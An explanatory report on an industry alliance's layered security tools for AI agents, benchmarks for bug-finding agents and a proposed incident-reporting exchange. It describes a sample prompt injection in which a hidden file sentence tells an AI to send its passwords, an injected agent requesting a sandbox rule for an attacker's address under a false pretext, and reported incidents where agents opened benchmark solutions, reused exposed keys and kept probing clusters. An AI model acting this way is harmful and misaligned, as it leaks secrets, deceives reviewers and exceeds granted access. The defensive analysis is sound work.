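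In November officials were discussing a milder way to discourage companies from using Chinese models. Companies that use them would have to disclose this on their websites, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTechNews carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed the plan, which was meant to deter companies without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* also names DoorDash, an alliance member. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

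Such a rule would let a bank keep GLM-5.2 ready for emergencies, but the bank might have to disclose that publicly. Some security teams would probably choose a weaker model to avoid the publicity. Others might not want attackers to know which model analyzes their logs.

Limits on chip exports could indirectly reduce the supply of open models. Amodei argues that Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips. If he is right, tighter controls would slow the development of the Chinese open models that defenders download, and Nvidia would lose sales. The controls would not affect weights that developers have already published.

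A law requiring tests before release would matter more for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot recall open weights. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model despite poor results. The alliance called for "rigorous evaluation" without saying who should carry it out or whether a bad result should stop a release.

China could also restrict the supply. In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. American defenders could keep using the copies they had but might not get the next version.

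## How does the alliance propose to secure agents that work across several clouds?

Alliance members propose to secure AI agents by putting a separate control at each layer of the agent stack, which limits the damage an agent can do if it makes a mistake or is tricked. This is harder across several clouds because no single company controls every system the agent uses. Members have contributed tools for every layer, most of them older than the alliance, but the alliance doesn't appear to have combined them into one system.

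An invented example illustrates the layers. Alder, a retailer, runs its software in Amazon's cloud. Birch, a small firm that writes Alder's checkout software, keeps its code in Microsoft's cloud. Alder's security team learns that Birch's code relies on an old open source library with a known flaw, so Mira, a developer at Alder, asks an AI agent to read Birch's repository and propose a patch. This setup is not a product of the alliance, and a real company could combine the tools differently.

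### Why securing the model is not enough

Suppose an attacker has hidden a sentence in one of Birch's files that instructs any AI reading it to send its passwords to an outside address. Security researchers call this kind of planted instruction a prompt injection. Alder can choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore such text, and that will usually work. But the agent may have to read thousands of files, and a single mistake could leak its passwords.

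NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, published on 21 August, distinguishes two kinds of control. Prompts, model safeguards and the harness influence what an agent is likely to do, while the environment it runs in determines what it can do. Under the same policy, the environment handles the same request the same way every time.

Nvidia's main evidence is the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It concedes that those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so the incidents don't show that a fully guarded model would have behaved the same way. The agents' behavior at Hugging Face is better evidence. They kept trying after thousands of failures, and a filter that misses one attempt in a hundred would let such an agent through many times. They also got into several clusters through a shared account, a flaw that no model safeguard could have fixed.

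Controls in the environment have a different weakness. A rule that lets an agent propose patches can't distinguish a good patch from sabotage, so the model's behaviour still matters. In Nvidia's design, the upper layers (the model and its harness) propose actions, and the layers below decide whether to allow them. A warning sign such as a high risk score can reduce an agent's access but never extend it.

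The alliance's own, longer list of layers runs from models and the context that agents receive, through harnesses, policy and identity, to recovery and a "trusted foundation" of hardware identity and protected keys, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*.

### Identity: which program is calling?

Companies often identify a program by a long-lived key. Anyone who copies the key can impersonate the program, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

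HPE, which joined the alliance at launch, contributes to an alternative called SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and proving those names, and to SPIRE, software that puts the standard into practice. Alder's administrators would first register the agent under a name such as `spiffe://alder.example/patch-agent` and list the properties a program must have to receive that name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next:

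1. A SPIRE helper program on Alder's machine obtains an identity document from Amazon's cloud and sends it to Alder's SPIRE server. The server checks the document with Amazon, so it knows which machine it is dealing with.
2. The server gives the helper a credential of its own and the list of programs that may run on that machine.
3. The AI agent starts and asks the helper for a credential. It needs no password to ask. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling and which user account it runs under, and compares the answers with the registered properties.
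4. If they match, the helper hands over a certificate with the agent's name in it, along with a private key. Both expire soon, and SPIRE replaces them automatically.

SPIRE can do the same in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, using the proof of identity that each provider issues to its machines.

Birch can check that Alder issued the certificate using only Alder's public keys, without knowing anything about Alder's machines. Alder publishes the keys at a web address, and Birch's systems fetch them every five minutes by default. In SPIFFE, this arrangement is called federation, and a firm like Birch can take part without running SPIRE itself. Birch must keep each customer's keys separate, because if it merged them into one list, one customer could forge another's identity.

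The certificate shows which program is calling but not whether that program is working as intended, so it stays valid even if Alder's agent obeys the hidden sentence. SPIFFE also relies on other safeguards to stop one program on a machine from stealing another's credentials. If equipment between the two clouds has to read the traffic, the companies may have to replace the certificate with a token, which anyone who intercepts it can reuse.

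### Permissions: what may it do?

Birch now has to decide what Alder's agent may do. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing such decisions as rules that software can apply. Birch's rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"spiffe://alder.example/patch-agent",
  action in [Action::"readCode", Action::"openPullRequest"],
  resource == Repository::"checkout"
)
when { context.user in Group::"alder-developers" };
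```

The rule lets the agent read one repository and open pull requests there if it is working for one of Alder's developers. A pull request is a proposed change that the repository's owners can accept or reject. Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code in `checkout` | Allowed | The rule covers this action and repository |
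| Open a pull request in `checkout` | Allowed | The rule covers this too |
| Merge its own pull request into the code | Refused | No rule permits merging |
| Read Birch's `payroll` repository | Refused | The rule covers only `checkout` |
| Read `checkout` with no developer behind the request | Refused | The condition in the last line fails |

The results don't depend on how the agent words its request or how good its reasons are. NVIDIA also describes Cedar's controls as "analyzable", which means software can examine the rules before anyone relies on them. Birch could check, for example, whether any combination of its rules would let an outside agent merge code.

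Cedar makes a decision only when another program requests one. If Birch's code host has an old administrative interface that skips the check, the rule has no effect there. Cedar also can't evaluate the patch itself, so someone at Birch still has to review it.

The last line of the rule depends on knowing which person the agent is working for. Cross App Access, an open protocol that Okta promotes, can supply that information. Without it, Mira might click a button that lets the agent use her account at Birch, and Alder's administrators might never know. Under the protocol, the agent's software contacts the login service that Alder uses for all its staff. The service checks that Mira has signed in and that the administrators allow this agent to reach Birch's code host. It then issues a signed statement, which the agent's software exchanges with Birch for a short-lived access token. Alder can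 see and cancel the connection in one place.

This works only if Birch supports the protocol and accepts logins from Alder's service. Cross App Access doesn't stop the agent from misusing its access once it has the token. In August, Okta was still developing its reference implementations for agents that run in Nvidia's OpenShell, which are working examples for other developers to copy.

Someone also has to turn a company's written policies into rules. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026) reports that Red Hat started the asago project for this on 4 August. Suppose Alder's policy forbids automated systems to share customer data with suppliers. Red Hat's *Introducing asago* explains that one component would extract the risks from that document and match them to IBM's catalogue of AI risks. Another would identify how this agent might break the policy,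 and existing testing tools would try to make it do so. If the agent failed, asago would recommend a fix, such as a guardrail, and test again. The records would link each control to the policy clause behind it, which would help Alder's auditors.

NVIDIA wrote on launch day that asago maps a company's requirements "directly to what agents are allowed to do at runtime", but Red Hat described a project in its early stages. Developers could try the policy-reading component and a separate tool that tests agents against prompt injection, while the rest was an initial design. Red Hat also predicted that asago would cut deployment time from months to days. Even when finished, asago would probably miss a risk that Alder's policy never mentions, and if it misread the policy, it would design the wrong tests.

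### Isolation: limiting what the agent can reach

Birch's rules protect Birch, but they don't stop the agent from sending Alder's files and passwords elsewhere. OpenShell, an open source program from Nvidia, addresses this by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the machine.

Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* describes three barriers that the Linux kernel enforces. One limits which files the agent can read or change. Another blocks dangerous requests to the operating system, such as attempts to gain administrator rights. The third blocks the sandbox's network access except through a supervisor, which checks every outgoing request against Alder's policy. The supervisor can distinguish reading from writing on the same website. According to NVIDIA, it also keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and inserts them into a request only after the request passes its checks.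 So if the agent obeys the hidden sentence, it shouldn't have Birch's real access token to send.

OpenShell has to be running before the agent starts. Nvidia's security staff argue that a control the agent can decline to use isn't effective. If the agent creates helper agents, each gets its own sandbox with limits it can't exceed.

The sandbox begins with no outside access, and Alder opens a path to Birch's code host. If the agent then tries to download a repaired version of the old library from a site that Alder hasn't allowed, OpenShell blocks the connection. It returns a message that identifies the site and the program that tried to reach it, shows that no rule allows the connection, and includes instructions for proposing one. The agent drafts a narrow rule, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. If the developer rejects it with a reason, the agent can try again with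 a narrower request.

An agent under an attacker's influence can use the same procedure. It might propose a rule for the attacker's address and say it is for a software download. The reviewer should therefore judge the rule itself, since the explanation comes from the agent requesting access.

OpenShell can also approve low-risk rules automatically, after checking that a proposed rule would not:

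- open the internal addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials;
- let the agent reach a site where it has credentials by a method the supervisor can't inspect;
- let a program use credentials at a new destination;
- allow a new type of web request where a program already has credentials.

The last check should catch an attempt to get permission to merge code, since merging usually needs a different type of request than opening a proposal does. Even if Alder approved the new rule by mistake, Birch's Cedar rule would still refuse the merge.

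But none of the four checks, as Red Hat describes them, tests whether a new destination is trustworthy. A rule for an unknown site that needs no credentials might pass, and the agent could then upload Birch's source code there. Red Hat says a security note on a proposal also prevents automatic approval, which may catch such cases. Alder would still be wise to have a person approve every new destination.

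OpenShell also can't prevent all misuse of access that Alder has granted. The agent is allowed to send pull requests to Birch, so it could paste Alder's confidential files into one. Nvidia lists this problem among common gaps, noting that an allowed API can still move data where it shouldn't go.

Red Hat's claim that a manipulated agent can't bypass controls in the kernel is too strong. Kernel developers have had to fix many flaws this autumn, and while most probably wouldn't let an agent escape from a sandbox, one might. Nvidia writes more cautiously that enforcement "is not infallible", partly because the policy itself can be wrong. According to Nvidia, administrators can change the policy's network rules while the agent works, but the file and process limits stay fixed once the sandbox exists.

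OpenShell is still young, and Red Hat includes it in its OpenShift AI platform as a developer preview. Nvidia has a commercial interest in OpenShell's success. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* points out that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run in it unmodified, so Nvidia could end up controlling the boundary around its customers' agents whichever model they choose. Because the code is open, other companies can change it or build their own version, which limits that power. According to Red Hat, OpenShell's backers include Google, which stayed out of the alliance.

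### The harness: turning instructions into code

If Alder tells the agent in its prompt to run the tests before proposing a patch, the model might not run them. Nvidia's NOOA, a research harness released when the alliance launched, lets developers write such steps as ordinary code.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a single Python class, which groups data with the functions that use it. A function that contains normal code runs normally. If the developer writes only three dots instead of code, the model does the work when the program runs, using the function's name and description as instructions. The developer also specifies what the function must return.

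Alder's developers might write an ordinary function that runs Birch's tests and leave the patch-writing function to the model. They could require the model to return the changed files, an explanation and the test results. If any of these is missing, the harness sends back an error and the model tries again. NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* describes the same approach in research on software flaws, where ordinary code checks that a crash happened, matches the reported flaw and can be reproduced. Developers can review and test an agent like this as they would any other program.

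These checks make honest mistakes less likely but offer little protection against an agent that is working for an attacker. A patch can have every required part and still contain a backdoor. The model acts by writing Python, which by default runs in the same process as the developer's own code. NOOA checks this Python for dangerous commands before running it, but Nvidia warns that the check is "not a containment boundary", since Python's ordinary command for opening files can give access to any file the process can reach. Nvidia tells users to run NOOA inside OpenShell or a similar sandbox. When its researchers ran NOOA on a set of puzzle games, they used several layers of sandboxing. NOOA's own check stopped the only escape attempt they found, but one attempt is too few to judge how well the check works.

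Amazon's Strands Agents is an older, more conventional toolkit. A developer supplies a model, instructions and a set of tools, and the model chooses which tool to use next. NVIDIA says developers can see everything the agent does and evaluate it in use. This would help Alder find out why the agent proposed a bad patch but wouldn't stop the patch.

Nvidia's security staff think security guarantees should not depend on any harness. Developers build harnesses so they can modify them, and a layer that is easy to modify can't reliably protect its own controls.

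### The supply chain: what went into the agent

If an attacker has tampered with the model, the libraries or the agent's instructions before Alder installs them, the agent may be unsafe from the start. Alliance members have contributed protection for all three.

Hugging Face's Safetensors is a safer file format for storing a model's weights. Some older formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. A Safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so Alder can load it without running hidden code. The format doesn't protect against a model trained to misbehave, because that model's weights are ordinary numbers too.

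Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, protects the open source libraries. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* describes two collections. One contains current versions of libraries, which Red Hat has rebuilt so that users can verify where they came from. The other contains repairs for certain older versions that companies still use. The second collection would suit Birch because the agent could propose replacing the flawed library with a repaired copy of the same version, so Birch wouldn't have to rewrite its code to fit a newer one.

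A digital signature lets Birch check that the repaired library came from Red Hat and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the repair works. Lightwell covers only eligible flaws, and Red Hat offers it to customers, so Birch might have to become one. Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer* says the fixes also go back to the original projects, where non-customers could presumably get them later.

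The third contribution is for agent skills, packages of instructions that teach an agent a particular task. Nvidia scans its skills for hidden instructions and other dangers, signs them, and publishes a card describing each one. Nvidia claims that defenders then know "exactly what an agent skill does". The signature lets them check who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it, but the scan can miss a cleverly written instruction. Signing skills also doesn't protect against the hidden sentence in Birch's repository, because the agent finds it while reading ordinary files.

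### Recovery: when something goes wrong anyway

An agent can also fail without being attacked. The machine may crash halfway through the patch, or the model's provider may have an outage. LangChain, which makes widely used tools for building agents, is adding ways for an agent to retry interrupted work, resume from a saved point and switch to another model if the first one fails.

Switching models could help in an emergency like Hugging Face's, but only if a developer sets the software to treat a refusal as a failure. Switching also risks sending Birch's code to a provider that Alder hasn't approved to receive it. OpenShell can prevent this by sending requests only to approved models.

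An agent that resumes from a saved point may still have the hidden sentence in its memory if it read the sentence before saving its work. It might also open the same pull request twice if it crashed before recording the first one.

For more serious damage, Veeam contributes Kanister, an open source tool that backs up and restores data on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. If the agent corrupted Alder's databases, Alder could restore them to an earlier state it knew was sound. To choose the right backup, it would have to know when the corruption began, which isn't always clear.

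A backup also can't recall data that the agent has sent elsewhere, and each company can restore only its own systems. If Birch had accepted a harmful patch, Birch would have to remove it and warn its other customers.

### Can a company use these tools as one system?

The alliance promises on its website that "portable defenses remain effective as models, vendors, and environments change". The individual tools support this fairly well. SPIRE can identify programs in the three largest clouds. OpenShell works with open and closed models, on a company's own machines or in the cloud. Furgale and colleagues tested NOOA with ten models from six developers, and each model passed more than 91 per cent of the tests of its ability to use the harness.

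The rules are less portable, because Birch writes its permissions in Cedar while Alder's OpenShell policy uses a different format. If the two companies agree to give the agent access to a second repository, each may have to change its own rules. Nvidia warns that splitting rules across many layers makes it hard to find the one that applies. A company that adopts the members' tools one at a time could easily create this problem.

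Some of the connections between the tools are also unfinished. When Red Hat described its OpenShell preview, it listed SPIFFE-based agent identity among the features still to come. Alder would therefore have to connect two of the most important tools itself or wait for a later version.

When the alliance launched, Campus Technology noted that it had announced no integrated platform, reference architecture (a standard plan for fitting the parts together) or release schedule. The alliance doesn't appear to have published any since. Nvidia has published several designs of its own. Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* lists an Open Agent Safety Platform from 28 September and a reference architecture for OpenShell from 21 October. Nvidia's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design* covers a related setup, in which agents run in a company-managed workspace instead of on employees' laptops.

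These Nvidia designs could become the basis of a shared one, but the safety platform relies partly on Nvidia hardware. The platform combines OpenShell with a monitoring product called Sentry and security controls built into Nvidia's BlueField-4 chip. A company without that chip can still use OpenShell, but not the complete design.

Most of the members' tools existed before the alliance did:

| Tool | Layer | Status at the launch on 27 July 2026 |
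|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identity | Older; already established in cloud computing |
| Cedar | Permissions | Older; Amazon made it open source in 2023 |
| Cross App Access | Permissions | Older protocol; Okta's examples for OpenShell were still in development in August |
| asago | Permissions | Newer; Red Hat announced it on 4 August |
| OpenShell | Isolation | Older; Nvidia announced it at its GTC 2026 conference |
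| NOOA | Harness | New; Nvidia presented it with the launch |
| Strands Agents | Harness | Older; Amazon released it in 2025 |
| Safetensors | Supply chain | Older; already a common format for model weights |
| Lightwell | Supply chain | IBM and Red Hat were already working on it |
| Nvidia's signed skills | Supply chain | Nvidia listed them as a contribution on 4 August |
| LangChain's frameworks | Recovery | Older; LangChain was adding the recovery features in August |
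| Kanister | Recovery | Older |

The tools' age is partly an advantage, since companies have had time to find the faults in projects like SPIRE and Safetensors. But companies could have used most of these tools without an alliance. The alliance's most useful addition would be a tested way to connect them, with agreement on which component takes precedence when two conflict. For now, Alder's engineers would have to work that out themselves, and a firm as small as Birch might have nobody who could.

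## How well do the members' security tools and models work?

Alliance members have good evidence that their tools can reproduce known software flaws, and one of those tools, Microsoft's MDASH, has helped find at least 26 new flaws in Windows. They have much less evidence that their tools for investigating intrusions or monitoring agents work, and some of the published figures measure only how widely a tool is deployed. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the tools.

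### What does a CyberGym score mean?

Several members test their bug-finding tools on CyberGym, one of the benchmarks whose solutions OpenAI's agents opened at Hugging Face. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*CyberGym*, 2025) built it from 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers had already fixed all of them.

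In the usual version of the test, called Level 1, the agent gets the source code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to write an input, such as a malformed image file, that crashes the program by triggering the flaw. The agent can try an input, see what happens and try again. Half of the programs have more than 387,000 lines of code.

To check the answer, the benchmark runs the input on the old version of the program and on the repaired one. Both contain sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The agent passes if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't.

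A score of 86.8 per cent means the agent passed about 1,308 of the 1,507 tasks. It doesn't show what share of the flaws in a new program the agent would find, because each task gives it a rough description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 solved about 9 per cent of the tasks with the description and 3.5 per cent without it. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, because sanitizers can detect them reliably, and almost all of these are in C and C++ programs.

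Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly since Wang and colleagues published it in June 2025, when the best combinations of model and harness solved about 20 per cent of the tasks.

### How did Nvidia and Microsoft get their scores?

Furgale and colleagues tested NOOA, Nvidia's research harness, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a command line, a to-do list and no special instructions about security. They blocked its internet access so it couldn't look up the published details of these old flaws, and they checked its recorded steps for cheating. The harness checked that each crash could be repeated and compared the agent's explanation with the description.

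| System | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | No internet access |
| OpenAI Codex with instructions for submitting answers | GPT-5.5 | 83.5% | Internet access |
| NOOA | GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | No internet access |
| MDASH, May 2026 | Several generally available models | 88.45% | Internet access not stated |
| MDASH, later version | The same models as in May | 96.5% | Counts any crash, including from the wrong flaw |

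NOOA beat plain Codex by almost 22 points with the same model and no internet access, but that gap may overstate how much the harness matters. Codex reached 83.5 per cent when the researchers told it how to submit its answers in the required form and also gave it internet access, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The researchers don't report a run with the instructions but without internet access, which would have settled the question.

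Nvidia calls NOOA the top-scoring open-source agent on the benchmark. The harness is open, but the model behind that score, GPT-5.5, is closed, so a defender who runs NOOA with an open model on its own machines may not get the same score. In Nvidia's own tests of how well models handle the harness, small models passed 71 per cent of the hardest exercises, such as keeping track of many items at once, while large models passed 94 per cent. Defenders with enough hardware to run a large open model have less to worry about, since GLM-5.2 failed only one of its 440 runs in the full set of tests.

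Microsoft announced MDASH's score of 88.45 per cent on 12 May in *Defense at AI speed* (2026). It was then the highest on the public leaderboard, by about five points. Microsoft's later post, *Beyond the benchmark*, reported 96.5 per cent after the company rebuilt much of the system. Microsoft kept the same models so that any gain would come from the system around them. The new figure isn't comparable with NOOA's 86.8 per cent, because it counts any crash, whether or not the agent triggered the described flaw.

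### How does MDASH find a flaw?

MDASH directs more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several different models. A search has five stages:

1. MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to it, to work out where an attacker could feed in data.
2. Auditor agents read the most promising code and write up each suspected flaw with the evidence for it.
3. Debater agents argue for and against each suspicion, mainly over whether an attacker could reach the code and exploit it. If a debater can't refute a finding, MDASH treats it as more credible.
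4. MDASH merges reports of the same flaw.
5. Prover agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, if that type of flaw allows such a test.

One of the flaws it found was in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The service copied a record about an incoming packet, but the copy pointed to the same memory as the original, and two parts of the program then each released that memory. An attacker could trigger the flaw with two network packets, without logging in, to corrupt the service and possibly run code with some of the highest privileges on the machine. The mistake involved six source files. Microsoft says the best evidence for it was another place in the same code where programmers had handled the copy correctly, and its auditor agents look for such contrasts.

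The debate stage keeps false alarms away from engineers, but it also rejects some real flaws. MDASH missed 52 CyberGym tasks in its later run. In ten of them, an auditor had found the right flaw but the debaters rejected it, sometimes because the auditor's description was too vague. In 34 others, the provers couldn't build a working input, often because the program accepted only complicated file formats such as fonts or PDFs.

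Microsoft also tested MDASH on a small device driver in which its staff had planted 21 flaws. The system found all 21 and raised no false alarms. The test is useful because Microsoft had never published the driver, so no model could have learned the answers, but it was only one run on one program. The company also reports that MDASH found 96 per cent of 28 past flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. These results may overstate how well MDASH works, because Microsoft designed its agents by studying past flaws and their patches, and it wrote a special add-on for proving flaws in the first component. Microsoft warns that the figures don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

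The new Windows flaws are better evidence. Microsoft credited MDASH with helping to find 16 of them in May, four of which it rated critical, and listed ten more in its later post. It released fixes for them, which made Windows safer for everyone who installed the updates. Microsoft didn't say how many false leads its engineers had to check or what the searches cost.

Outsiders can't download MDASH, so defenders who want a tool they can inspect and run independently, as the alliance recommends, will have to use something else. Microsoft opened a larger preview on 2 June and connected MDASH to its Defender security product, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*, but companies still have to sign up for the private preview. Microsoft has since added its own small security model, described in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*.

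### Do a few points on CyberGym matter?

By August several systems had scored above 90 per cent on CyberGym. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* puts the security company's own system first with 97 per cent, followed by the Chinese company Sangfor's with 93.2. MDASH had 91.0 per cent and Atlas, from the alliance member Wiz, had 90.9. The leaderboard figure for MDASH is lower than Microsoft's own figure of 96.5, probably because the leaderboard excludes crashes caused by a flaw other than the target.

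TrendAI's system solved nearly a third of its tasks without using AI. It draws on more than 15,500 stored inputs that had triggered other flaws, and it learned from its successes and failures over 60 rounds of development. A company might well want to work this way on its own code, but the score doesn't show how well the system would do on its first attempt at an unfamiliar program.

The share of faulty tasks in the benchmark is also larger than the gaps between the leaders' scores. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 tasks in November and found inconsistencies in 338, or 22.4 per cent. In 110 tasks, the description and the official patch matched a different flaw from the one in the reference crash. In 205, the repaired program still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so an agent could follow the description correctly and still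 fail.

They then examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that Hugging Face used. It had passed 85.3 per cent of the tasks, but in 89 of those passes it had apparently triggered the wrong flaw, and in ten more the evidence was too poor to tell. Without these, its score fell to 78.8 per cent. Ding and Wu relied partly on AI models to make these judgements and say someone should check them independently. Still, the 6.5-point correction is larger than the gap between sixth-placed DARKNAVY, on 90.8 per cent, and first-placed TrendAI. NOOA's check on the agent's explanation should catch some wrong crashes, but it can't help when the description itself is wrong.

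In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, alliance member depthfirst argues that the industry should move on from that benchmark, and that the difference between scores of 90 and 95 per cent may mostly reflect tuning for it. The company wants tests that require an agent to find an unknown flaw, prove it exists, fix it and check that the fix broke nothing, and that also count false alarms. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers most of this with 920 flaws from 139 projects. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which also tests finding and patching flaws, had a leading score of about 80 per cent in early November. Nvidia and Microsoft would tell defenders more by publishing results on tests like these than by raising their Level 1 scores by another point.

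### Why might a high score not carry over to a live network?

GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely between tests. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym but solved 12 of 100 tasks in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026). It never got through Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

BB Arena tests models on websites and APIs. The agent gets no source code or hints, and it has to complete four steps of an attack to solve a task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 tasks. BB Arena also offers such tasks as AI training data, so it benefits when its tests look hard. On CyberGym, by contrast, the agent gets the source code, is told what kind of flaw to look for, and only has to crash the program.

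Turning a crash into an attack is much harder than triggering one. GPT-5.5 solved more than 80 per cent of CyberGym's tasks in several harnesses, but *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that the model produced working exploits for only 120 of its 898 tasks. This matters less to defenders than to attackers, since a crash is usually reason enough to fix a program. But a company with thousands of possible flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could use so that it can decide which to fix first.

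Attackers often don't need a memory error, so a tool could score 100 per cent on CyberGym and still miss the exposed keys and the shared account with excessive permissions that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face.

CyberGym also tests agents without an opponent. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report on 466 matches between AI agents, notes that high scores on such leaderboards mostly come from agents working alone. On a live network, an intruder can try another path when a defender blocks one, and a defender's scan can slow down a service that customers are using.

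Strong models can still do well outside CyberGym. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that the two Astra models have since beaten Zero Energy. But a defender can't infer that kind of ability from a CyberGym score, and none of these broader results includes the members' own harnesses.

### How good are the tools for investigating and monitoring?

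CrowdStrike trained Nvidia's small open model Nemotron Nano to turn plain-English questions into database queries for LogScale, its system for searching security logs. An analyst might ask, for example, which accounts had logged in from two countries overnight. Nvidia reports that the model was 96 per cent accurate in CrowdStrike's internal tests, but doesn't say how many questions the tests included, how hard they were or what counted as accurate.

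The figure measures one useful step in an investigation, not how many intruders CrowdStrike catches. The remaining four per cent could also matter, because if a faulty query runs normally and returns nothing, the analyst may conclude that nobody broke in.

CrowdStrike's triage study is closer to a measure of security. It found that a specialised version of the same small model sorted alerts better than much larger models did. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the numbers behind its output, and calibrated it so that a verdict with 90 per cent confidence should be right about nine times in ten. A security team could then let the model close alerts when its confidence is very high and send the rest to a person. This is a good argument for small open models, which are cheap to run. But NVIDIA's summary gives no error rates, and a customer would need to know how many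 real attacks the model dismissed with high confidence.

The two companies have also tested attacking and defending agents against each other. The defending agents used a customised Nemotron 3 Super to write rules for detecting attacks. Nvidia says the companies ran the test in an isolated copy of the kind of computing system it builds, so the results don't show how often the rules would raise false alarms in a system used by a real company's staff.

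Cisco has released two small models called Antares, which point to where a known flaw is in a codebase. NVIDIA gives no accuracy figure for them. They could save a developer a lot of reading, but finding a flaw is only part of the work. In MDASH's later CyberGym run, far more of the misses came from failing to prove a flaw than from failing to find it.

Uber's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), monitors agents already in use. It reconstructs what each agent did, from the user's request through the agent's reasoning and use of tools to the outcome. It runs a quick check on every session and a slower, more thorough check on suspicious ones. Uber has published key parts of the code.

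ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 computers and other devices. These figures show that the software can keep up with a large company, but not whether it detects attacks. To show that, Uber would have to report how many harmful sessions ADR caught and missed, and how many harmless ones it flagged. If ADR wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, Uber's security team would have more than 200 false alarms to check every day.

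### What has happened since August?

Other members have published bug-finding tools. Capital One released VulnHunter, Visa released its Vulnerability Agentic Harness, and Cloudflare offers its harness as a skill that other companies can add to their agents. Microsoft has released several tools for testing AI systems, including PyRIT, which automates attacks on them, and RAMPART, which turns past incidents into repeatable tests for developers. NVIDIA described all of these tools in August but gave no results. Anyone can download and test such tools, which is an advantage over MDASH, but independent testers don't appear to have published comparisons.

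There is also little evidence of adoption outside the alliance. *I tried NVIDIA's new agent framework NOOA with a local LLM* (Morishige, 2026) describes how an engineer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod ran NOOA in August with a local model on one of Nvidia's desktop computers and tried to reproduce its published tests. This shows that an outsider can get the software and try it, but not that any company relies on it.

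Among the alliance's members, Microsoft's engineers use MDASH on Windows, the Azure cloud and the company's identity systems, and Uber runs ADR every day. But both companies built these tools for themselves, and Microsoft seems to have found its 26 published Windows flaws before the alliance existed.

One of the largest published results since August came from a company outside the alliance. OpenAI reported on 4 November, in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, that a single run of its system had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, and used OpenAI's closed cyber model. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to fix the flaws. Alliance members haven't published a comparable result for an open model.

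## How would the SAFE incident exchange work?

Companies that joined the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would report security incidents involving AI agents in confidence. The exchange would look for common causes and publish advice on preventing them. The alliance released a draft for public comment on 4 August 2026. Members would have four business days to report an incident and 30 days to publish a first account of it. They would get no legal protection in return, although the aviation scheme on which the alliance modelled SAFE relies on such protection. SAFE was still a draft in early September, and the alliance doesn't appear to have adopted it since. (It has no connection with the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress.)

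Coordinated disclosure, which Akrites uses for software flaws, is meant to end in a fix, but many agent failures can't be fixed that way. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that if a model gets into places it was supposed to stay out of, "there's no patch to issue". The same agent may also behave differently next time. Hugging Face could patch the flaws in its servers, but no patch would have corrected the shared account with too many permissions, or OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alert.

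### Which incidents would members report?

Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would have duties. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the drafters want SAFE to include AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, and critical infrastructure operators. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers".

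Members would report any incident in which an AI system:

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

The last item gives operators a reason to stop an agent as soon as they become suspicious. It would have covered OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test continue, but only if staff suspected that the agents were probing a live system.

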